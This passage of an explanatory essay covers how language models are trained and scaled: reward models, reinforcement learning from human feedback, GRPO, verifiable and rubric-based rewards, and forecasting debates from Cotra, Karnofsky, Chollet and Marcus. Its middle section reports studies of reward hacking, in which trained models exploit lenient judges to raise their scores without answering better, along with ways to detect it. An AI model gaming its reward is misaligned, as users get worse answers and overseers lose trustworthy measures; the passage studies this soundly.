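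Adding 100 to both scores would not change the formula's result. A reward model therefore learns which reply is better but not whether either is good enough, which was the limitation Minsky saw in comparators. The formula also puts all replies on a single scale. If half the customers want a short apology and half want a full explanation, the scores reflect a compromise that may suit neither group.

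Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write it, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the model's response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that change is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers. Its scores may mean little for very different answers, and training will push the model toward any answer that the reward model scores too highly.

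How much damage this does is hard to measure with real people, since it would take a very large number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model whose preferences counted as the truth. They fitted a second reward model to the gold model's choices, optimised language models against the second one, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, which they called over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

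$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now stand for constants that depend on the reward model and its data. With made-up values of 2 for $\alpha$ and 1 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at 2.7 when $d$ is 2.7 and is back to zero when $d$ reaches 7.4. Any training past that point leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

Rafailov and colleagues later found the same general shape in methods that learn directly from the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They treated GPT-4's judgements as the truth. The 2022 formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The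 obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons, but Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

These experiments probably understate the difficulty in one respect, because a gold model's preferences are always settled, while people, like Simon's client, may not have made up their minds.

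### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can train a model without human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes checking the model's final output and ignoring the steps that led to it. A program compares the model's answer with a known result, or runs its code against tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With this score, called a verifiable reward, developers don't have to show the model how to solve the task.

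The kiwi problem, whose correct total is 190, can illustrate one update with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Suppose the model currently answers 185 half of the time, 190 a quarter of the time and 160 a quarter of the time.

1. The model answers the question four times, and its answers are 190, 185, 185 and 160.

2. The program compares each answer with 190 and gives the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.

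3. Each reward becomes an "advantage", which measures how much better that answer did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

4. The update makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. To keep the sums short, treat each possible answer as a single choice with its own adjustable number $s$, and let its probability be proportional to $e^s$. With a step size of 1, each $s$ changes by the total advantage of the samples that gave that answer, divided by four. That is +0.43 for 190, −0.29 for 185 and −0.14 for 160.

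After this one step, the model answers 190 about 39 per cent of the time, 185 about 38 per cent and 160 about 22 per cent. Real updates are much smaller, and they change parameters that the model uses for every other problem, so practice on one problem can help with the next. Many systems also cap each update. Yin and colleagues, who used a related method, gave the model no further credit once a token's probability had moved more than 20 per cent in the rewarded direction.

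In a real model, each answer is a long chain of tokens that all share one advantage. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens for a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One wrong digit at the end would make all 12,000 less likely, including the sound reasoning, while an answer with two mistakes that cancel out would get full credit. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

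If the kiwi problem is replaced with "Write an essay on why the Roman Republic fell", the model can still write four essays, and the arithmetic in the last two steps would work as before, but the program has nothing to compare the essays with. It could count words or spelling mistakes, but the model would then learn to optimize those counts. A business decision, such as whether to open a second shop, does eventually have a result. But that result takes a couple of years and depends on the weather and the competition as well as on the decision, and the owner can't open the same shop four times to compare outcomes.

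The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this contrast into a prediction. He holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means five things:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
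- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- solutions can be ranked, and not just passed or failed.

One of Wei's examples with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. Other tasks are much harder to check. Checking the facts in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose but would take years to test. Wei therefore expects a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger at checkable tasks than at others.

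The researcher Andrej Karpathy made a very similar argument in November 2025, saying that verifiability best predicts which work AI can take over. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, he says the environment must let a model start over, make many attempts and receive a reward.

The way training updates work supports the argument, since quick, accurate checks allow a great deal of practice. Wei's historical evidence is weaker. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers have mostly measured progress on checkable tasks, so the record is limited evidence of how fast AI improved at the others.

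Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests. This is what Simon meant by preparing a problem for a solver. Whoever writes the key or tests then has to make the judgement, and they may miss something. For example, code can pass all its tests even though a human reviewer would reject it.

### Marking from a list

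Rubrics extend this preparation to questions with no single right answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training question its own list of criteria, each with a weight $w_j$. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion ($c_j$ is 1 if so, and 0 if not). The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

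$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150. Two of the rubric's seven items are essential: using the right formula and recommending about 150 units. Others include explaining why the first dose is only partial, showing the calculation and using the patient's data correctly.

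In one version of the method, each essential item counts 1 point, each important one 0.7, each optional one 0.3 and each pitfall avoided 0.9, and the items for this question add up to 5.3. A response that applies the formula correctly and uses the patient's data, but then recommends all 780 units, a dose five times too large, would still earn at least 1.7 points, about a third of the total. A doctor would presumably give it nothing, but in a weighted sum one mistake can't cancel the credit for everything else.

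Rubrics worked better than the alternatives that Gunjal and colleagues tried. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on health conversations and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave a score of 20.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning with a judge that marked each response from 1 to 10 gave 23.9 per cent. The score was 31.7 per cent when the judge was also given a reference answer, and 35.9 per cent when it was given a rubric based on the reference answer. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0 per cent. Written criteria and reference answers both help, but for a truly loose task there may be nobody who already knows a good answer.

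GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation. This proved to be a weakness when several of the same Scale AI researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained some models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the best models of the time (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the judges' marks.

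With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's marks soon levelled off. Early in training on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met since the last check. By the end they rejected 65 per cent. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They marked a two-part requirement as met when the response satisfied only one part, gave credit for a claim that the response only implied, or accepted a response that was merely on the right topic.

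Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would not have solved the problem. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the stronger judge with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when marking from the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when marking without it. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

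The likely reason is that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and under 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble, so the model learned to put everything in. The researchers show only a correlation, and they trained each model only once. Their panel also consists of language models, which could share blind spots. But the explanation fits an odd result in the earlier study, where removing all the pitfalls from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. HealthBench's own criteria also mostly reward including things, so it would be poor at detecting the difference.

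Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They took the answers a model gives when it can see the rubric and measured how likely it was to produce those answers without seeing it. This measure closely followed the panel's marks and stopped improving at about the same time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's marks and those of a stronger judge from a different model family, while acknowledging that the stronger judge can also be wrong. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them. This gives researchers a controlled case to study, but developers are more concerned about biases that nobody planted.

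Essays remain hard to grade even with a rubric. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that ready-made judges and model-generated rubrics undervalue expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. Training on these scores would make a model's writing worse while increasing its reward.

### Does practice on checkable tasks help elsewhere?

If models can practise properly only on checkable tasks, that practice would be more useful if it carried over to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not become better at other things. The training method seemed to explain the difference, so they trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, in two ways on the same mathematics problems. One version imitated worked solutions from a stronger model,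 and the other received a verifiable reward for right answers.

Training by imitation and training with a verifiable reward both improved the base model's mathematics. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the base model scored 69.2 per cent, the models trained by imitation about 42 per cent, and the model trained with a verifiable reward 70.0 per cent. The verifiable reward also improved the model's programming score from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent, while imitation made programming worse.

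Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage because the model learns from answers it would already give, so its behaviour changes less. When the researchers asked the models to write a resignation email, 14 tokens differed from the base model's ranking of likely words in the model trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 158 in a model trained by imitation. Many of the 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which suit a mathematical proof but not a resignation email.

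This is good evidence that practice in mathematics can carry over to other tasks, but Huan and colleagues scored all of those tasks by accuracy, and even their "non-reasoning" tests have right answers. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) also shows transfer from one checkable task to another. Training a much more capable model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks with hidden tests raised its scores on six other programming benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The paper adds that the training tasks and reward favour every change observed in the model's behaviour.

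Yin and colleagues tested the step to uncheckable tasks. Earlier comparisons had changed the training questions and the type of reward at the same time, so they varied each separately, using 5,000 questions and the same training method throughout. They judged the results on mathematics (MATH500), short programs (HumanEval) and two sets of open-ended requests, for which a judge model compared the answers with those of a fixed rival. These are some of their results for Qwen3-4B (per cent):

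| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers helped with open-ended requests. It produced about 45 per cent of the improvement that chat training gave on AlpacaEval and about 70 per cent on Arena-Hard. But training on more questions with checkable answers may not close the gap with chat training. A model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

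Surprisingly, the model trained only on chat requests, without being given right answers, did nearly as well in mathematics as the one trained on mathematics. Training with checked answers kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems (14.3 against 11.7 per cent). Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already reflect something about correctness. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group got better results by combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones than by using either alone.

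These numbers call for caution because the models are small and no person read the answers. A reward model provided the training signal and a judge model graded the results, so a bias shared by both models would look like an improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues have shown how far a judge's preference can depend on what it is asked to look for. Length and formatting don't explain the gap, which remained on Arena-Hard after a correction for both (77.0 against 62.8). Open-ended requests are also not always loosely specified. "Write a short poem about rain" lacks a success test but is otherwise fairly complete. None of these studies measures whether practice on checkable problems makes a model better at working out what a manager wants done with the invoices.

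### New abilities, or better odds?

There is a related dispute about what reinforcement learning adds in the first place. Yue and colleagues measured it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. For a single problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each try,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that gets a problem right only 2 per cent of the time has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Allowing many tries (a high $k$) therefore reveals abilities that a model rarely uses.

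In mathematics, programming and problems involving images, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single try. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than the trained version at 128 tries. In one experiment, longer training improved the model's results on a single try but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 tries.

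The researchers read the base model's working on the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain its success. The trained models' answers were also mostly ones that the base model was already quite likely to give. The researchers concluded that this kind of training makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones, whereas imitating a stronger model can add them.

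The replies accept most of the measurements but not the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of the total number solved. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly hid the gains. Training only on a group of the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds large gains from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, although it tested only one family of models on two mathematics benchmarks.

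*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that suggests the two sides are closer than they sound. A long solution succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a problem needs 100 steps and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will solve the problem about once in 38,000 tries. At 99 per cent per step, it will solve the problem on more than a third of its tries. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it now solves a problem that was practically out of reach. Whether to call this a new ability seems to me mostly a matter of words.

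The model must already get some answers right for training to help, as the four answers about kiwis suggest, because a group with no right answer teaches it nothing. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters failed at its cause-and-effect problems both before and after training, while models with 7 billion or more often benefited. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that, across the field, training mainly improves the odds of success where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of what it can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) takes up the still open question of how training can combine old skills into new ones.

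For loosely specified work, raising the odds that a single attempt succeeds may matter more than it appears from this debate. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 tries is useful if a program can pick out the one good answer. When nobody can write that program, somebody has to read all 256 attempts at dealing with the invoices, so a model whose first attempt is likely to be good is much more useful.

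## Why was model size thought to limit performance on ill-defined problems?

By 2020 language models could write fluent paragraphs, but nobody could rely on one to plan a project or do research. One possible explanation was that neural networks were the wrong kind of system for such work. Another was that they were the right kind but far too small. If size was the problem, their failures on open tasks showed little about what the same method could do later.

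Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who both worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in detail that model size matters. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. A year later, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky summarised her work and replied to its critics.

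Their typical example of a hard task was scientific research, which requires asking good questions as well as answering them. Research is loosely specified, but it is also long, difficult and new, and neither author tried to separate these properties.

### Bees, mice and people

Karnofsky says the cost of training depends on the size of the model and the type of task. He assumes that larger networks can generally learn more complex tasks. Cotra compared networks with brains to estimate how large a network would have to be for the hardest human tasks.

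Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated how much computing the human brain does, and she explained the central figure in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The brain has up to $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between brain cells. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten arithmetic operations, which makes roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. The cells themselves may do complicated things too, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so each would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse to change the result.

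Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, or $10^{16}$ operations a second, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (she compares cameras with eyes). The model would not need every human ability, which partly offsets this. A network of the usual design running at that speed would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion.

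Karnofsky estimated that large networks before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain. GPT-3 was a bit smaller than a mouse's brain, and would have to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to come within range of a human's. People who complained in 2019 that neural networks could not do research were therefore judging networks about the size of a bee's brain. Karnofsky thought the record so far fitted this comparison, since the most impressive honeybee abilities that an Open Philanthropy intern could identify seemed feasible for AI.

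### The cost of practice

A large network still has to learn the task, and some tasks take much longer to practise than others. A network can sort a million photographs with little compute, but a million attempts at a scientific paper would take a great deal, because each one involves months of thinking.

Cotra measured this with the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience, in seconds of work at human speed, that a trainer needs to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. In the interview with Filan, she said that a language model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately, a program playing the strategy game StarCraft may find out after ten minutes whether it won, and a student may work on a hard mathematics exercise for an hour before checking the answer. Effective horizon length is a property of the training problem, whereas the later and better-known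 "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how long a task a finished model can complete.

Her formula for the training compute $C$ is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations the model performs per second of thought, $H$ is the effective horizon length in seconds, and $P$ is the number of parameters. The term $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples the model needs. Cotra took $K$ to be 1,700 and $\alpha$ to be 0.8, based on earlier training runs, so larger models need more examples, but not quite in proportion to their size.

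Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a network sized between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and $10^{11}$ operations per second of thought. It would need $1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^9)^{0.8}$ examples, or about 65 billion. In the table, the horizon starts at one second and rises to the hour she assumed for learning a game, and then the network becomes ten times larger. The costs use her 2020 price of one dollar per $10^{17}$ operations.

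| Parameters | Horizon | Examples | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1 second | 65 billion | $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $65,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 hour | 65 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $230 million |
| 30 billion | 1 hour | 410 billion | $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ | $15 billion |

The longer horizon multiplies the compute required by 3,600, because each example now contains 3,600 seconds of thought. Making the network ten times larger multiplies the number of examples needed by $10^{0.8}$, or 6.3. Each second of thought also takes ten times as much compute, because the compute per parameter stays about the same, so the total rises 63-fold.

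The game-learning model would have cost around 200 million dollars and would not have been worth much, so Cotra found it unsurprising that nobody had built it. Researchers had tried meta-learning, which means training networks to learn new skills efficiently, with limited success. Cotra suggested that their models had been too small and their horizons too short. Her explanation is more specific than a general appeal to size because it includes a rough estimate of how much computing should have been enough.

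She thought the horizon might be much longer than an hour for a transformative model. People learn new skills quickly because evolution selected brains that do so, and natural selection operates on feedback that comes about once a generation. If training had to work similarly, each example might last months or years. Her median estimates for training were $10^{31}$ operations if horizons of up to about 17 minutes were enough, $3 \times 10^{34}$ for horizons of up to about twelve days, and $10^{38}$ for longer ones. Training GPT-3 had taken roughly $10^{23}$, so even the lowest estimate was 100 million times higher.

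The exponent of 0.8 was uncertain too. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that the most careful large-scale measurement for language models later gave an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 1, a tenfold increase in size would require 100 times as much compute instead of 63.

A task's looseness affects the formula only through the horizon, $H$. Cotra lists several things that lengthen the horizon, including slow consequences, rare feedback, and feedback that only roughly tracks what the trainer wants, all of which are common when a task has no clear success test. But the formula has no term for a goal that nobody has stated. For example, "Put these two invoices somewhere sensible" is a loose request, but its horizon is short because the task takes a minute and the manager can react at once.

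Cotra expected networks trained on short horizons to do much of a personal assistant's work, such as booking restaurants and routine shopping, even though this work is full of loose requests. She expected this provided that the work could be divided into short, fairly repetitive pieces, with a clear set of examples or a clear environment to practise in. Somebody has to supply these, and Karnofsky acknowledged that arranging a huge number of tries at an important task might be prohibitively difficult. In that case, more computing power would not help.

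### Can a long task be split into short ones?

Karnofsky describes a way to avoid the extra training that long tasks would otherwise need. Writing an essay looks like a long task, but a model could instead practise adding a good next sentence to an unfinished essay. Once it does that well, it can write a whole essay by repeating the step, without being trained on a million complete essays. He therefore considered it crucial whether the most important tasks can be broken up in this way.

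Cotra suggested that a trainer can reward intermediate steps. In the interview she gives the example of making coffee, where the model could be rewarded for reaching the kitchen, before there is any coffee to judge. She also suggested that a model could separately learn the short steps of reasoning that people combine into long decisions. For example, the owner of a company may decide to sell it because the offer exceeds what the company is worth, and may judge its worth by how many new users it could attract. She added that long-range skills sometimes hardly matter. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had a horizon of about two minutes, far shorter than a game, but it beat human players because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

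How much this helps depends on how well short skills carry over to long ones, and Cotra showed how sensitive the result is to that. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training examples goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the rest goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. If $q$ is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If $q$ is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training costs about 150,000 times as much. No one had measured $q$ for any important job.

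Epoch's researcher concluded from such uncertainties that the formula is hard to use for forecasting. Running a company has a horizon up to 100 million times longer than balancing a pole on one's hand, if the horizon is measured only by how long results take to appear. But much of what a manager learns probably comes from quicker feedback, so putting years into the formula would overestimate the training required. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) gives some direct support for dividing goals into subgoals, which made training more stable. Agents trained on shorter tasks could also often do longer ones without further training.

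Those tasks included Sudoku and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, which have fixed goals from the start. Loosely specified work is harder to split because the parts depend on one another and some appear only during the work, as with Simon's architect. Even in Karnofsky's example, whether a sentence is a good next sentence depends on what the essay is for. Similarly, Cotra expected language models to make more mistakes in keeping a long story consistent than in grammar.

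She also thought that some skills would extend to longer tasks by themselves. She wrote that a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length would probably learn the rules of arithmetic and then handle numbers of any length. The results of Lake and Baroni's tests with longer answers and Shojaee and colleagues' tests with larger puzzles are less encouraging.

### The case against size

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, expected more layers and more data to hide a limitation of neural networks without removing it. In his 2017 essay *The limitations of deep learning*, he described a network as a smooth mathematical curve fitted through its examples. Such a curve can give good answers only between or near the examples, which he called local generalisation. People can also deal with situations unlike any they have met, by building abstract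 models and reasoning with them. In one of his examples, landing a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or even millions of launches to learn the right settings, whereas engineers can work them out from physics.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguished skill from intelligence. With enough data, a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at a given task, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the system would learn something else. He proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it gets.

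Gary Marcus reached a similar conclusion from the mistakes that language models make. In a 2020 article, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who accidentally pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis argued that the model had learned how words go together but very little about what they refer to, and that more data would make its language more convincing without making it trustworthy. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

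Cotra agreed with much of this. She noted that DeepMind's StarCraft program had practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players train for a few. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and she doubted that researchers would write such a learning method by hand. The disagreement was about whether ordinary training, at a large enough scale and over long enough horizons, could produce a network that learns efficiently. Lake and Baroni showed in 2023 that it can on a very small scale, though only for exercises like those their network had practised.

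Karnofsky replied that he doubted there is a deep or stable difference between pattern recognition and true understanding, and suggested that understanding may be what very good pattern recognition looks like. He observed that people, too, often seem to understand something until they meet it in an unfamiliar setting and their reasoning breaks down. He thought the critics could be right but would not bet on it, partly because they had not defined real reasoning well enough to predict reliably what AI would find difficult.

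The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers is a problem for both sides. It used separate mechanisms for its memorised answers and its rule, so in that case the distinction between a pattern and a rule is more than a matter of degree. Yet the same training produced both mechanisms, although Chollet could fairly object that the network never had to handle numbers outside its familiar range.

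Karnofsky's complaint about vague predictions does not apply to all of the critics' work. In the 2017 essay, Chollet imagined a collection of millions of product descriptions, each paired with the program engineers wrote to meet it. He claimed that no deep learning model could learn from these pairs to write a program from a description. Product descriptions leave a great deal open, so this was a clear prediction about loosely specified work. It now looks wrong, since language models write working programs from descriptions, though their developers also use reinforcement learning and let the models run and correct their code.

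### Are brains a useful yardstick?

Even if larger networks learn more, the size of the brain may not show how large a network needs to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected powerful AI sooner than Cotra did, called forecasts based on biology a trick that never works. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict when people will build spaceships. Because the moon travels through space, the scientist measures it and works out when ships will be that big.

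Earlier forecasts of this kind had also gone wrong. Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which they put between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out the computation needed to find the right program to run on that computer. Her formula was meant to estimate that computation, but it still starts from the brain's computing power.

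Estimates of the human brain's computing power are very uncertain, and Carlsmith's ranged from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. If the low end is right and the estimates for other animals shrink in proportion, GPT-3 had already passed the mouse by a wide margin, and its size explains much less of its failures. It is also unclear what a network of a certain size should be able to do. Cotra's team judged DeepMind's StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a honeybee, but Alexander asked which ability was being compared, since bees do not play StarCraft. Similar size does not predict similar ability when GPT-3 has learned to write paragraphs and a mouse has learned to find food in a field.

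Cotra defended the comparison as better than the alternative, listing what AI has achieved and judging how much remains. She had heard some people conclude from such lists that human-level AI was a thousand years away, because AI had automated only a tiny share of jobs, and others that it was a couple of years away, because AI could already see, hear and use language. Operations per second can at least be measured. Karnofsky came to use the method to set limits on the date rather than to forecast it precisely, as the title of *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates. He accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

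For loosely specified tasks, the comparison gave a reason not to assume that the failures of small networks were permanent, but much less reason to expect success at a particular size. Someone who blames every failure on insufficient size is no longer making predictions.

### What each side predicted

Karnofsky thought that as networks approached the size of a human brain, developers might be able to train them to do anything that takes a person about one second of thought. Cotra expected short-horizon training to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 per cent of the economically valuable work that people do, starting with jobs like customer service and routine programming. Projects with slow feedback would come later unless somebody found a way to split them up. On this view, the same methods should succeed at increasingly open tasks as developers spend more on training.

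If Chollet and Marcus were right, larger models would keep improving on tasks that resemble their training data but would still fail at simple tasks that are really new. Errors like the deadly juice would become rarer but would not disappear. Real progress on unfamiliar or open tasks would require a change of method rather than a larger model.

Cotra has since concluded that she was too cautious. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

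In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander looked for the source of Cotra's original error. She had been roughly right about the growth in spending and the falling price of computing, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the figure was about 3. Alexander credits her with foreseeing that progress would come from computing power. But by the figures he cites, the computing used for training grew about 3.6-fold a year, so better algorithms contributed nearly as much, and size alone explains less of the progress than it first appears.

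Chollet changed his assessment of the newest systems but not his view of model size. In December 2024, after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the puzzles he had designed to test learning, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, and that more computing power would not have given GPT-4 this ability. In a 2025 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said that larger pretraining runs had not produced it either, and credited methods that let a model adapt while it works on a problem. Marcus was less impressed by the newest systems, and in 2025 he welcomed Shojaee and colleagues' puzzle results as a heavy blow to language models. He also argued that o3's successes with a code interpreter supported his case for combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

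Alexander considers the same change of method, in which models do more computing before they answer, too small to be the kind of breakthrough that would have upset Cotra's forecast. Karnofsky had allowed in 2021 that some new ideas might be necessary, and thought researchers could well find them within a few decades. So o3's abilities, as Chollet explains them, are consistent with both Karnofsky's forecast and Chollet's own objection to size. The history of commercial models cannot settle the matter, because their developers changed the size, data and training method at the same time. To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train small and large models in the same way and compare them on the same tasks.

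## What does making a model larger improve, and what does it leave unchanged?

The best-known comparisons of small and large models trained in the same way measure how well the models predict text. For Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, this meant training more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the pretraining loss:

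$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The loss has three parts:

- $E$, which they estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure what comes after "My favourite colour is".
- $A/N^{\alpha}$, with $A = 406.4$ and $\alpha = 0.34$, is the cost of having a limited number of parameters. Even with perfect training, a small network cannot represent everything that helps to predict text.
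- $B/D^{\beta}$, with $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$, is the cost of training on a limited amount of text.

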